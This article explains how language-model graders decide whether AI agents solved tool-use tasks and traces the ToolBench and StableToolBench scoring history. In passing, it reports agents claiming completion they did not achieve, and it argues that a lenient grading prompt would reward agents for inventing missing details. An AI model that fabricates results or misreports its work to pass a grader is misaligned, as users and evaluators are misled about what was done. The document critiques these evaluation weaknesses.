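# Language models as graders of task completion: solved-or-unsolved verdicts and the instructions that shape them

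## What a task-completion grader reads, returns and gets wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, browsing or running code, and then reports back. The user's request, such as finding a hotel near a conference and checking whether it takes dogs, is the query. The agent's last message to the user is the final answer, and the full record of the run (the agent's reasoning and actions, what the tools returned, and the final answer) is the trajectory. Developers compare agents by running them on the same set of queries, called a benchmark, and reporting the share of queries each agent satisfied.

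In much of this research, a second language model, the grader, decides whether the agent completed the requested task in each run. Papers also call the grader a judge, an evaluator or an autorater. It receives instructions and some record of the run, and it returns a verdict, usually "solved" or "unsolved". The agent's success rate, called the pass rate in some benchmarks, is the share of runs graded "solved". This rate depends on the agent, the grader model and the wording of the grading prompt, although leaderboard readers usually treat it as a property of the agent alone.

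### Why a language model does the grading

A program is usually the better grader when it can check the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends deterministic code where possible, language models where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. Code is fast and cheap, and it gives the same verdict every time. If an agent's last message is that it has booked a flight, a program can check the database to see whether the reservation exists.

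Code grades poorly when a correct answer can take many forms. The same guide describes a benchmark whose checking code penalised the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". A request for a market overview has no expected string. On a live website, the right answer may change between the day someone writes the task and the day the agent attempts it, and the evaluator has no access to the site's database.

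*Fara-1.5* (2026), a project that builds training environments for agents that operate a computer, uses different checks for synthetic environments and live websites. In the synthetic environments, the developers compare the database before and after the run, row by row, and a language model judges whether the difference matches the change the task intended. For tasks that only require looking something up, they compare the final answer with a stored one. On live websites they have neither the database nor a stored answer, so language models write a rubric for the task and score the trajectory against it. People could do this too, and their judgement is the usual standard for checking a grader, but they are slow and expensive across thousands of runs.

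### What the grader reads

*Veritas* (2026), a paper on automatically writing verifiers for agent tasks, distinguishes the task statement, the environment's initial state, the agent's trajectory, and the environment's final state. A grader may receive any combination of these, and many receive only a small part. The solved-or-unsolved prompt in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), a benchmark of agents that call web services, includes only the query and the final answer.

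One reason to grade only the final answer is that agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced more than the path it took. But the final answer is the agent's own account of what it produced, and some faults don't appear in it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, describes an agent that issues a refund without the required eligibility check and sends the customer the same reply as after a proper refund.

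There are many options between the bare answer and the full trajectory. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) wrote prompts for customer-service runs that vary the evidence while asking much the same question. One version gives the grader everything, and another leaves out only the agent's closing message. Another removes all the agent's prose, leaving the user's requests, the tool calls and the tool results. A further version adds the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions, which the agent never saw.

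A reference answer changes the grader's task more than any of these. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) give the grader a question, a proposed answer and the verified correct answer. The grader then has to decide whether the two answers agree, which is a narrower question than whether a request was satisfied. Most open-ended agent tasks have no reference answer, so the wording of the prompt has to define what counts as success.

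### The parts of a grading prompt

A grading prompt can be very short. Advani's shortest variant reads "Task complete? JSON: {completed, confidence}", which leaves the model to decide what "complete" means. Longer prompts include some or all of six parts: a role, a definition of success, rules for special cases, wording about strictness, worked examples and an output format.

The role is a sentence that describes the model as an evaluator and names what it evaluates, such as a customer-service agent, but it is seldom enough to decide a hard case.

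Grading prompts differ in how they define success. Under the *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* prompt, the grader decides whether "the need of the query is satisfied", which mostly means completeness. The answer must attempt every part of the query, and the grader assumes the facts are right unless an error is severe. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt requires correctness. It allows equivalent forms of the same answer but fails a response for one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. An answer that covers every part of a question but gets one figure moderately wrong could therefore pass under the first prompt and fail under the second, with both graders following their instructions correctly.

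Rules for special cases cover what a general definition leaves open, such as refusals, partial answers, requests with several parts and tasks that nobody could complete. Suppose the agent finds the hotel but ignores the part of the query about the dog. Under the *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* rules, the run is unsolved because the agent didn't address the whole query. The prompt in *CodeTool* (2025), written for the same family of benchmarks, has a third label, "Unsure", for answers that solve part of the query. Whoever computes the success rate must then decide how to count unsure runs.

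Graders need a separate rule for impossible tasks. *MMG2Skill* (2026) studies agents that learn skills from written guides. Its judging prompt tells the grader to treat an agent's "done" as only a claim, and "cannot finish" as a hypothesis to check against the evidence, because stopping with good reasons is correct when a required tool is missing or the instructions contradict each other. Without that rule, a grader may fail every agent that stops, including those that were right to stop.

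Strictness wording sets how much doubt the grader should tolerate in any kind of answer. A leniency instruction, such as "DO NOT BE TOO HARSH" in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, tells the grader to accept imperfect answers. Advani's skeptical variant instead warns that agents sometimes claim completion without having executed the required actions. Small differences in how a prompt defines success can also change the strictness. "Sufficient to solve the query" and "a genuine attempt to address the query" could both pass for neutral descriptions, but they set quite different standards.

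Worked examples show the grader responses that have already been judged. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt has fourteen. The most useful are pairs that give a right and a wrong response to the same question. Examples of near misses matter most for a success rate, because a set with only perfect answers and flat refusals doesn't show the grader how to judge the responses in between.

The output format lets a program count the verdicts, but it also sets the order of verdict and explanation and the labels a grader can choose from. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have shaped it, though this is less of a problem for a model that reasons before it starts its reply. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* asks for the status and then the reason, whereas *MMG2Skill* puts the assessment last so that it follows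 from the evidence already listed. The labels matter because a grader with only two must choose one even when it cannot tell whether the task was completed. Anthropic recommends letting the grader return "Unknown" when it lacks information, and a verifier in *Veritas* may return no verdict.

### Two kinds of error

Researchers measure a grader's errors by comparing its verdicts with a reference, normally the labels that people gave the same runs. A false pass is a run that the grader marked solved and people labeled unsolved. A false fail is the reverse. This comparison treats the human labels as correct, but if the task is vague, the correct verdict may be unclear. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it.

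Sensitivity is the share of truly solved runs that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of truly unsolved runs that it fails. As Mohammadi points out, neither depends on how many solved and unsolved runs the test set contains, so they carry over to other test sets better than most summary scores. Both can still change with the kind of runs being graded, because subtler failures would lower almost any grader's specificity.

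Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference, and it does depend on the mix. If people count 90% of the runs as solved, a grader that passes everything is 90% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance given how often each of them says solved, and divides by the largest value that difference could have:

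kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The grader that passes everything scores 0 because its 90% agreement is exactly what chance would produce.

None of these measures shows directly whether a grader's errors are mostly false passes or false failures. For that, Vaugrante and Hagendorff use the leniency rate, the share of a grader's errors that are false passes. Other papers define leniency differently. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), for example, defines it as the grader's average total score minus the true average, which also grows with the number of errors. Mohammadi's judges look for faults, so a "positive" there is a flagged run, and what Mohammadi calls sensitivity corresponds to specificity here.

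### From error rates to the measured success rate

Let p be the true success rate, the share of runs that the human reference calls solved, and m the share that the grader calls solved. Runs reach the solved pile in two ways. A share p of all runs is truly solved, and the grader passes a fraction of those equal to its sensitivity. The remaining 1 − p is truly unsolved, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

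m = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship, and anyone who knows both error rates can solve it for p.

If an agent truly solves 40% of its queries, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, the agent's measured success rate is m = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.38 + 0.09 = 0.47. That is seven percentage points too high, even though the grader is right about 89% of the runs.

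Now swap the two error rates, so that sensitivity is 85% and specificity 95%. The measured rate becomes 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. Here are both graders on 1,000 runs, of which 400 are truly solved:

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 85% | 95% |
| Solved runs passed | 380 | 340 |
| False fails | 20 | 60 |
| False passes | 90 | 30 |
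| Unsolved runs failed | 510 | 570 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Leniency rate | 82% | 33% |
| Measured success rate | 47% | 37% |

These graders have similar accuracy and kappa, but the success rates they report for the same agent differ by ten points.

Rearranging the formula shows how the bias behaves for other agents:

m = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

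The lenient grader's expected pass rate is 0.15 + 0.80p, where p is the agent's true solve rate, so an agent that solves nothing still scores 15%. The strict grader's is 0.05 + 0.80p. Both shrink differences between agents, so a true improvement of ten points appears as eight. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader of this kind overstates the solve rates of weak agents and understates those of strong ones. The grader switches from overstating to understating where p equals the false-pass rate (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates, which is 75% for the lenient grader and 25% for the strict one.

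If one grader with fixed error rates judges every agent, the gaps between scores shrink but the ranking stays the same. Comparing scores from different graders can reverse the ranking. For example, an agent that truly solves 50% of its queries scores 45% with the strict grader, while an agent that solves 40% scores 47% with the lenient one.

### How one line of wording moves the rate

The lenient and the strict grader could be the same model with one sentence changed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, explains how. It supposes that each run presents the grader with some amount of evidence that the query was satisfied, that solved runs tend to present more of it than unsolved ones, and that the two groups overlap. The grader passes every run above a threshold, the criterion. How far apart the two groups lie is a separate quantity,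 the discrimination, which researchers write as d′. In the standard version, with two bell curves of equal width,

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of its area to the left. For the lenient grader this is 1.64 + 1.04, for the strict one 1.04 + 1.64, so d′ is 2.68 in both cases. The two graders are equally good at telling solved runs from unsolved ones, and only their thresholds differ.

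In the table, moving from strict to lenient turns 100 verdicts from unsolved to solved. Of those runs, 40 were truly solved and 60 were not, so the grader gains 40 correct verdicts and loses 60. Accuracy falls by two points because the gains and losses nearly cancel, while the measured success rate rises by ten points because all 100 changes go in the same direction.

A leniency instruction can produce this shift by lowering the amount of evidence the grader requires to call a task solved, without adding any information about a run. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on language models that oversee other models' work, describes the same threshold in terms of rejection, as the amount of evidence of a problem that an overseer requires before it rejects the work. *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that the criterion is "a property of the model together with the prompt", so a developer who validates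 a grader under one wording has not validated it under another.

The division between threshold and discrimination is approximate, because one change to the instructions can affect both. For example, a new rule on partial answers may give the grader information it lacked about what people count as solved, which improves its verdicts as well as shifting them. A single error rate can't show whether the verdicts have improved or only shifted. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) makes this point about models that check mathematical solutions. If a checker rejects less correct work than before, it may have become better at distinguishing correct work from faulty work, or it may only have become more lenient. Its verdicts on faulty work are also needed to tell which.

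How far a given line moves m also depends on the answers. A change of tone should not affect the verdicts on clear successes and flat refusals, which are far from any reasonable threshold. It can affect the verdicts on answers with a missing part, a vague figure or a plausible claim that the grader cannot check, and a benchmark of long, multi-part requests produces many of these.

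## ToolBench's pass rate and its repair, 2023 to 2024

ToolBench, released in July 2023, was an early large benchmark whose scores came from a grader's verdicts. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *ToolLLM*. They collected 16,464 APIs from an online marketplace. An API is an interface through which a program requests data or an action from a web service. ChatGPT then wrote queries that called for these APIs, and 1,100 of those queries form the test set. Many have several parts. One sample query in the instructions given to ChatGPT asks for cat facts and basketball news to inspire a kitten's name, plus a hotel for the kitten's party.

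ChatGPT wrote the queries from the APIs' documentation and was instructed to make up details such as street addresses. As a result, some queries contained contact details or links that didn't exist, and no agent could have satisfied them. Qin and colleagues also had no reference answers to grade against, because the services' replies changed over time and each query could be solved in countless valid ways. Their grader, ToolEval, was a set of prompts for ChatGPT, at that time GPT-3.5, which judged first whether the query was solvable with the APIs the agent had and then whether the agent had solved it.

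### When a refusal counted as a pass

An agent could end a run by submitting a final answer or by explicitly giving up. Qin and colleagues set out ten rules for labeling the result:

| Query | How the agent ended | Circumstances | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Final answer | Resolves the query completely | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | Refuses or doesn't resolve the query, after the agent tried every API and got no valid information | Pass |
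| Solvable | Final answer | Refuses or resolves only part, although the tools gave valid information | Fail |
| Solvable | Final answer | Leaves the grader unable to tell | Unsure |
| Solvable | Gave up | Tried the APIs extensively and got nothing helpful | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave up | Called only a few APIs, or got valid information | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | Resolves the query after all | Pass |
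| Unsolvable | Final answer | Refuses | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | Makes up a result and reports success | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Gave up | Any | Pass |

Six of the ten rules lead to a pass, and only two of those six require the agent to have resolved the query. The other four pass an agent for stopping properly when the query was unsolvable or every API had failed. This is fair to an agent with broken tools, but it means the pass rate is not the share of users who got what they asked for.

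A query counts as solvable if at least one available tool might help with it, but an agent that receives valid information must resolve the query completely to pass. If a query asks for a hotel and basketball news, and only the hotel search works, an agent that reports the hotel and admits it found no news fails. An agent whose every call failed can apologise and pass. The rules don't cover an agent that gets nothing useful from a few APIs, leaves the others untried and apologises in its final answer. By analogy with giving up early, it should fail.

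For each run, ToolEval collected at least four verdicts and took the majority. Voting reduces random variation in the verdicts, but it doesn't remove bias. If a grader passes a certain faulty answer 70% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts passes it 84% of the time. Qin and colleagues found that the resulting labels agreed with those of human annotators 87.1% of the time.

Later studies used prompts that were simpler than the ten rules. *EcoAct* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of agents that load tools only as they need them, reprints the prompts it took from ToolBench. In the prompt for checking the answer, the grader must always mark "a sorry message" as "Unsolved", along with any reply that isn't a positive or straight response. It marks other replies "Solved", "Unsolved" or, if the answer isn't enough to decide, "Unsure". In another prompt the grader compares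 the final answer with the tool outputs, and in a third it judges whether the task is solvable. The ToolBench developers released a new version of ToolEval on 29 September 2023, according to project notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. That may be why the rules and the prompts differ.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, traced how the verdicts combined into a pass rate. If the grader judged the query unsolvable, the run passed whatever the answer was. If it judged the query solvable, a solved answer passed, an unsolved one failed, and an unsure one passed or failed at random. If it was unsure about the query, a solved answer passed and any other passed or failed at random. A refusal could therefore still pass, but only when the grader doubted that the query was solvable. An invented success on an impossible query now passed automatically, though it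 fails under the ten rules.

### Nineteen solved answers and a 33% pass rate

To test how stable this procedure was, Guo and colleagues ran a GPT-3.5 agent on the same 200 queries six times in February 2024. The agent used chain of thought, which follows a single path of steps, in three runs and depth-first search, which lets it abandon a path and try another, in the other three. Qin and colleagues had reported that depth-first search raised ChatGPT's average pass rate from 40.2% to 64.8%.

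The last column of this table gives the highest pass rate possible under the published counts. This is the rate if all the solved and unsure answers were for solvable queries and every random choice produced a pass.

| Run | Queries unsolvable | Queries unsure | Answers solved | Answers unsure | Reported pass rate | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought 1 | 23 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 33.0% | 31.0% |
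| Chain of thought 2 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Chain of thought 3 | 40 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| Depth-first 1 | 68 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Depth-first 2 | 59 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 46.5% | 58.0% |
| Depth-first 3 | 54 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 55.0% | 55.5% |

In the first run, the grader judged 19 answers solved, but the pass rate was 33.0%, or 66 passes. So at least 47 of those passes went to answers the grader had not judged solved.

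The published numbers are not fully consistent. Under the stated rule, the first run could have had at most 23 + 9 + 19 + 11 = 62 passes, or 31%, which is below its published pass rate. The second run exceeds its limit by two passes. The third depth-first run is within its limit, but reaching its published rate would require 34 of 35 random choices to come out as passes. ToolEval took several verdicts per run, and the counts may summarise them differently from the pass rates, though this is a guess.

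The verdict counts alone show a problem. All six runs used the same queries, so the grader should have judged the same number unsolvable each time, but that number ranged from 23 to 68. It averaged 31 in the chain-of-thought runs and 60 in the depth-first runs, while the average number of answers judged solved rose only from 18 to 20. Depth-first runs averaged about 33 more passes than chain-of-thought runs, and the roughly 30 extra unsolvable verdicts could account for nearly all of that gain.

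Resolving "unsure" at random affected the pass rate less than changes in how many queries the grader judged unsolvable. The first run had about 20 random choices, enough to shift the pass rate by roughly one percentage point in a typical repetition. Between the first and third chain-of-thought runs, the grader judged 17 more queries unsolvable, which could shift the pass rate by as much as 8.5 points.

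Many of the services had also stopped working by then. When Guo and colleagues called all 16,464 APIs, only 44.4% responded successfully. On these 200 queries, ToolLLaMA, the agent that Qin and colleagues had trained for the benchmark, scored 34.0% with depth-first search, down from the 57.0% originally reported. The pass rate doesn't show how much of such a drop comes from broken services and how much from the grader.

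### AnyTool drops the solvability verdict

*AnyTool* (Du, Wei and Zhang, 2024), published a month before *StableToolBench*, showed how much the solvability rule could inflate a score. Its agent, also called AnyTool, searches the whole API pool for tools that might help with a query. For agents like this, ToolEval judged solvability against only the APIs the agent's own search had selected. If the search missed the APIs a query needed, ToolEval labelled the query "non-solvable" and counted the run as a pass.

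Du and colleagues wrote ToolBench's pass rate as

R = (non-solvable + solved) / (non-solvable + solved + unsolved)

and replaced it with

R = solved / (solved + unsolved)

Suppose an agent finds useful APIs for 60 of 100 queries and solves 30 of them. Its pass rate under the old formula is (40 + 30) / 100 = 70%. A worse agent that finds useful APIs for only 20 queries and solves 10 scores (80 + 10) / 100 = 90%. If every query counts as solved or unsolved, the scores are 30% and 10%, and the better agent ranks higher. Du and colleagues tested an extreme case by choosing the APIs at random. GPT-4, as grader, labeled most queries non-solvable, and the pass rate under the old formula was 99.0%.

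This casts doubt on one of ToolBench's original findings. When Qin and colleagues replaced the reference APIs for each query with five that their search model had picked, ToolLLaMA's average pass rate rose from 66.7% to 67.3%. They concluded that the search had found better APIs. It may have, but under their rules irrelevant APIs could raise the score too. Their other measure, the win rate, which compares two agents' runs on the same query, also rose, but it is not independent evidence because a run labeled "pass" automatically beat one labeled "fail".

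The new formula is fair only if every query can be solved, so Du and colleagues reviewed the test set by hand. They removed queries that lacked essential information, such as those about "my friend", and queries with fake details, such as links that don't exist. They also removed queries that named a particular API, which they considered unrealistic and hard to grade, and queries too broad to evaluate, such as a request for popular movies on one site. That left 632 of the 1,100 queries.

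Under the new protocol, ToolLLaMA with its own search model averaged 20.4% on the unfiltered queries, compared with the 67.3% that Qin and colleagues had reported. The formula cannot explain the whole drop, because Du and colleagues also used a stronger grader and reran the agent later, when more of the services may have failed. AnyTool scored 44.8% on the same queries and 58.2% on the filtered set.

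Retries may also inflate AnyTool's own scores. After each attempt, GPT-4 checks whether the answer resolves the query, and if it doesn't, the agent searches again, on average 4.6 times per query. GPT-4 also gives the final verdict, so each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. If GPT-4 wrongly accepted 10% of faulty answers, independently each time, an agent that made five faulty attempts would have a 41% chance of a false pass. Errors on the same query are seldom independent, so the real effect would be smaller. In one subset, human evaluators agreed with GPT-4 on 96.5% of AnyTool's answers, so only a few of those could be false passes.

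Other researchers adopted the protocol. In November 2024 Zhang and colleagues used the filtered queries, the new formula and ToolBench's prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader. The prompts still let the grader answer "unsure", but the formula has no term for that label.

### StableToolBench fixes the set of queries

Guo and colleagues kept the solvability judgement but made it once, in advance, for all agents. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 whether each query was solvable, using a prompt that allowed only two replies. A query was unsolvable if it gave invalid or insufficient information, and solvable if the available tools were enough. According to the paper, "more than two models" had to consider a query solvable, which would mean all three. The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *StableToolBench* page, describes a majority vote, which would mean two. The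 vote left 765 of the 1,100 queries.

The 765 remaining queries are 133 more than survived the manual review for AnyTool, partly because Du and colleagues also removed queries that were unrealistic or vague. But the models also made mistakes. On 100 solvability questions that three people had labeled, Gemini Pro was right 82% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 80% and Claude 2 71%. GPT-3.5, which had made these judgements in ToolBench, was right 65% of the time. If the three voting models erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 87% of the time, but the true figure is probably lower because models tend to find the same cases difficult. Some of the 765 queries are therefore probably impossible, and an agent that correctly refuses them is marked as failing. The advantage over ToolBench is that these mistakes are now the same for every agent.

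To replace the dead services, Guo and colleagues stored earlier API responses and had GPT-4 Turbo simulate the missing ones. Scores then hardly changed when they disabled half of the working tools. A simulated response only has to be plausible, so if the user asks for today's temperature, an answer with any reasonable number can count as solved, even if it is wrong.

The new measure is the solvable pass rate, or SoPR. GPT-4 Turbo grades each answer with ToolBench's prompt. Guo and colleagues give the scores as 1 for solved, 0.5 for unsolved and 0 for unsure. This order is almost certainly a mistake. If it were right, the share of unsure answers would be at least 1 − 2 × SoPR. ToolLLaMA scored 25.2% on one group of queries, which would mean that at least about half of its answers were unsure. A later score of 18.6%, listed in the project's documentation, would require at least 63%. In the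 six repeat runs, the share was between 5% and 11%, though the grader was GPT-3.5.

With the two scores exchanged, an unsure answer earns half a point, which matches the average result of ToolBench's random choice but removes the random variation. Guo and colleagues also graded every run three times and averaged the results. The gradings usually differed by one or two points.

Repeated grading with one model doesn't show what happens when the model changes. The first SoPR results, from February 2024, used a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the grader. The developers later concluded that this version could be unstable and regraded with the April release, apparently on the same February runs. These are the average scores of the four GPT agents that used depth-first search:

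| Agent | Preview grader | April grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 73.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 69.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 69.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 68.1% | 63.0% |

Every score fell, by between 5 and 13 points, and the agent in last place moved to first. If each grader's error rates had been the same for every agent, both graders would have ranked the agents in the same order. So if the runs were the same, at least one grader must have graded some agents more leniently than others. The preview grader was the same model as the agent it ranked first, so it may have favored answers like its own, although these scores can't establish that.

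One of ToolBench's main findings, that depth-first search outperforms chain of thought, still held after the repair. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 46.6% with chain of thought and 63.0% with depth-first search on a fixed set of queries, where extra unsolvable verdicts could not have raised the scores.

### Why agreement with people ranged from 68% to 96.5%

All three projects checked their graders against people, with very different results:

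| Study | Grader | Answers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | GPT-3.5, majority vote | Up to 900 | 87.1% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4 | Probably 115 | 96.5% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Probably 115 | 73.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 74% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 68% |

The figure of 115 is an inference. Du and colleagues drew their sample from a subset that had 115 queries after filtering, and their two percentages correspond exactly to 111 and 85 agreements out of 115.

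ToolBench's 87.1% is not directly comparable with the rest, because it measures agreement on the final pass or fail, not on whether the answer solved the query. If the grader judges a query unsolvable while the annotator considers it solvable and solved, both record a pass and are counted as agreeing. GPT-3.5 did much worse when other researchers tested its verdicts on answers alone. The difference between its 73.9% and 68% could be due to chance, since a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

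GPT-4's two results differ by more than chance would explain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 84% for the 50 answers in *StableToolBench* and 91% to 99% for the 115 in AnyTool.

The mix of solved and unsolved answers doesn't explain much of the difference between the results either, because correcting for chance agreement leaves them about as far apart. AnyTool's pass rate on the subset was 52.2%, so if the human check used the same runs, about half of the answers were solved. Chance agreement is then about 50%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.48 for GPT-3.5. Guo and colleagues don't report the mix in their sample, but if it was also near half, GPT-4 Turbo's kappa was about 0.48. For ToolBench's final labels, kappa would be about 0.71 if people passed as many runs as the grader did.

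The choice of queries and answers is a more likely cause. Du and colleagues had removed vague queries, on which people and graders are most likely to differ, and they checked the answers of a single agent. Guo and colleagues drew their questions from experiments with several agents, and only language models had screened the queries, so borderline answers may have been more common in their sample.

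The graders also differed, even where both were called GPT-4. Du and colleagues used a version of the original GPT-4. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, whose versions gave verdicts different enough to reorder the leaderboard. The "unsure" label may also have mattered, because if people had to choose between solved and unsolved, every "unsure" from the grader counted as an error.

The percentages make the human labels look more reliable than they are. Du and colleagues asked people whether a solution adequately addressed the query, and annotators could apply different standards to partial answers and polite refusals. Qin and colleagues found that even experts often disagreed about which of two runs was better. If annotators were stricter about missing parts in one study than in another, the same grader would get different agreement scores even if its verdicts stayed the same.

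None of the three studies separates false passes from false fails, so their results can't be used to correct a success rate. GPT-4 Turbo's 74% means it misjudged 13 of 50 answers. The measured success rate for that sample could be anywhere from 26 points too high, if all 13 were false passes, to 26 points too low, if all were false fails.

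## The "do not be too harsh" prompt of March 2025

In March 2025 the StableToolBench developers published a successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, with a new score called Final Answer Completeness (FAC). FAC is the share of queries that the grader marks "Solved" rather than "Unsolved" after seeing only the query and the final answer. The developers left out the trajectory because users need the answer and care less about how the agent reached it.

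ToolBench's prompt for checking answers is a few lines long and has no rule for multi-part queries, empty results or factual errors. The FAC prompt covers all of these and adds a leniency instruction in capital letters. Other researchers writing grading prompts at about the same time handled these cases quite differently.

### The rules

The prompt opens with a general definition that counts the query as solved if its "need" is satisfied. It then lists four conditions for "Solved", three for "Unsolved", and four further guidelines.

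The first condition requires the answer to provide the information the query needs, and to do so "well". It then relaxes this requirement, because the answer doesn't have to be perfect and "only needs to make a genuine attempt to address the query".

The next condition limits the grader to judging completeness, with an exception for severe factual errors. The developers don't explain this choice, but the reason may be that the benchmark's tools are simulated. As in the first StableToolBench, a language model simulates them. The developers trained this one, called MirrorAPI, on requests and replies from more than 7,000 real APIs. A grader that checked a simulated temperature against the real weather would fail an agent that had used its tools properly.

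A separate condition requires the answer to a multi-part query to address every part. The last condition for "Solved" covers empty results. If a user asks for concerts in a small town and there are none, an answer that says so is correct, and the grader should accept it. The grader should also accept an answer reporting that the information isn't available, or that the agent found nothing "after reasonable attempts". ToolBench's older prompt told the grader to fail anything that wasn't a "positive/straight response", so the grader could fail correct answers of this kind.

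An answer is "Unsolved" if it includes a refusal or an apology, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", or doesn't engage with the query. It is also "Unsolved" if any part of a multi-part query is "not well addressed", or if a severe factual error makes the information much less useful.

The guidelines begin with "VERY IMPORTANT: DO NOT BE TOO HARSH." The sentences after it repeat that the answer can have flaws and only needs to be a genuine attempt. Under the next guideline, the grader should assume the information is right and not check it against its own knowledge, except where a severe error conflicts with common knowledge. Under the last two, it should disregard how the agent reached the answer and not expect an explanation of it.

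Worked examples follow the guidelines, but the published version replaces them with the placeholder "xxxx". The examples may have settled cases that the guidelines leave open, so a grader using the published prompt may behave somewhat differently from the original.

### Where the rules conflict

The prompt sets two standards for multi-part queries. To be solved, an answer must attempt every part, but it is unsolved if any part is not *well* addressed. Suppose a user asks for a phone's price and battery life, and the agent gives the price but says only that the battery life is good. The agent has attempted both parts but addressed only one well, so both labels apply.

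The prompt doesn't specify which rule takes precedence. The leniency line is the only instruction marked as very important, so a grader could reasonably follow it when the rules conflict and choose "Solved". The grader might even excuse a part that the agent left out entirely, because the line requires a genuine attempt at "the query" and doesn't mention its parts.

The rules on apologies and empty results also conflict, because people and language models often apologise when they report that they found nothing. Under these rules, "I'm sorry, but there are no concerts in the town this week" should fail as an apology and pass as a correct empty result. Read literally, the apology rule fails any answer that *includes* an apology, even a complete answer that starts by apologising for its length. Two agents with identical findings could then get different verdicts because one was more polite.

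"Not available" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody publishes the information, or that the agent's tool was down. The user learns something about the world only in the first case, since the second is just a failure by the agent. The phrase "after reasonable attempts" seems meant to separate the two, but the grader never sees the attempts and has to rely on the agent's account of them.

The exception for severe errors has a similar problem, because one rule defines "severe" by how much the error damages the answer's usefulness and another by whether it conflicts with common knowledge. An air fare listed at half the real price could ruin a travel plan without contradicting common knowledge. To notice any error, the grader must also use the knowledge it was told not to use. In practice the exception probably covers only absurd errors, such as a temperature of 400 degrees in Paris.

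Together, the rules on accuracy and completeness favor agents that make things up. An agent that invents the missing part of an answer has addressed the whole query, and the grader treats the invention as true, while an agent that says it couldn't find that part has left the query incomplete and, if it apologises, breaks a second rule. ToolBench had a prompt for comparing the final answer with the tool outputs, which offered some protection against this, but FAC has no equivalent. Training an agent to maximise FAC would reward it for filling gaps with plausible details.

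### How other prompts treat refusals and partial answers

*CodeTool*, a paper on an agent that calls tools by writing code, revises the same ToolBench prompt but treats partial answers differently. It reports that scores had been unstable because models disagreed about how fully an answer must resolve the query. The revised prompt keeps three labels but changes their definitions. An answer is "Solved" if it is sufficient, "Unsure" if it solves only part of the query or the grader can't tell, and "Unsolved" only if it contains nothing helpful. The paper reports that the verdicts became much more stable but gives no figures.

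An example in *CodeTool* shows how its grading differs from FAC's. A user asks for the usernames and follower counts of everyone who follows a Twitter account, plus a cursor (a marker for fetching the next page of results). The agent finds the usernames but not the counts or the cursor, and admits that it hasn't fully completed the task. *CodeTool* labels this answer "Unsure", while FAC's multi-part rule makes it "Unsolved".

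The drawback is that "Unsure" now covers both an answer that is clearly half complete and one that the grader can't assess. Both presumably earn half a point, assuming that the paper repeats the first StableToolBench paper's mistake of swapping the scores for "unsure" and "unsolved".

The developers still call the result SoPR, the solvable pass rate, so a reader who saw only the scores would not know that the definition of success had changed. With depth-first search, ToolLLaMA averages 53.2% in *CodeTool* and 22.9% in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*. The grading prompt is only one possible reason for the gap. The two projects also used different grader models and sources of tool responses, and the CodeTool developers dropped 185 of the 765 queries because they couldn't reproduce the tool calls.

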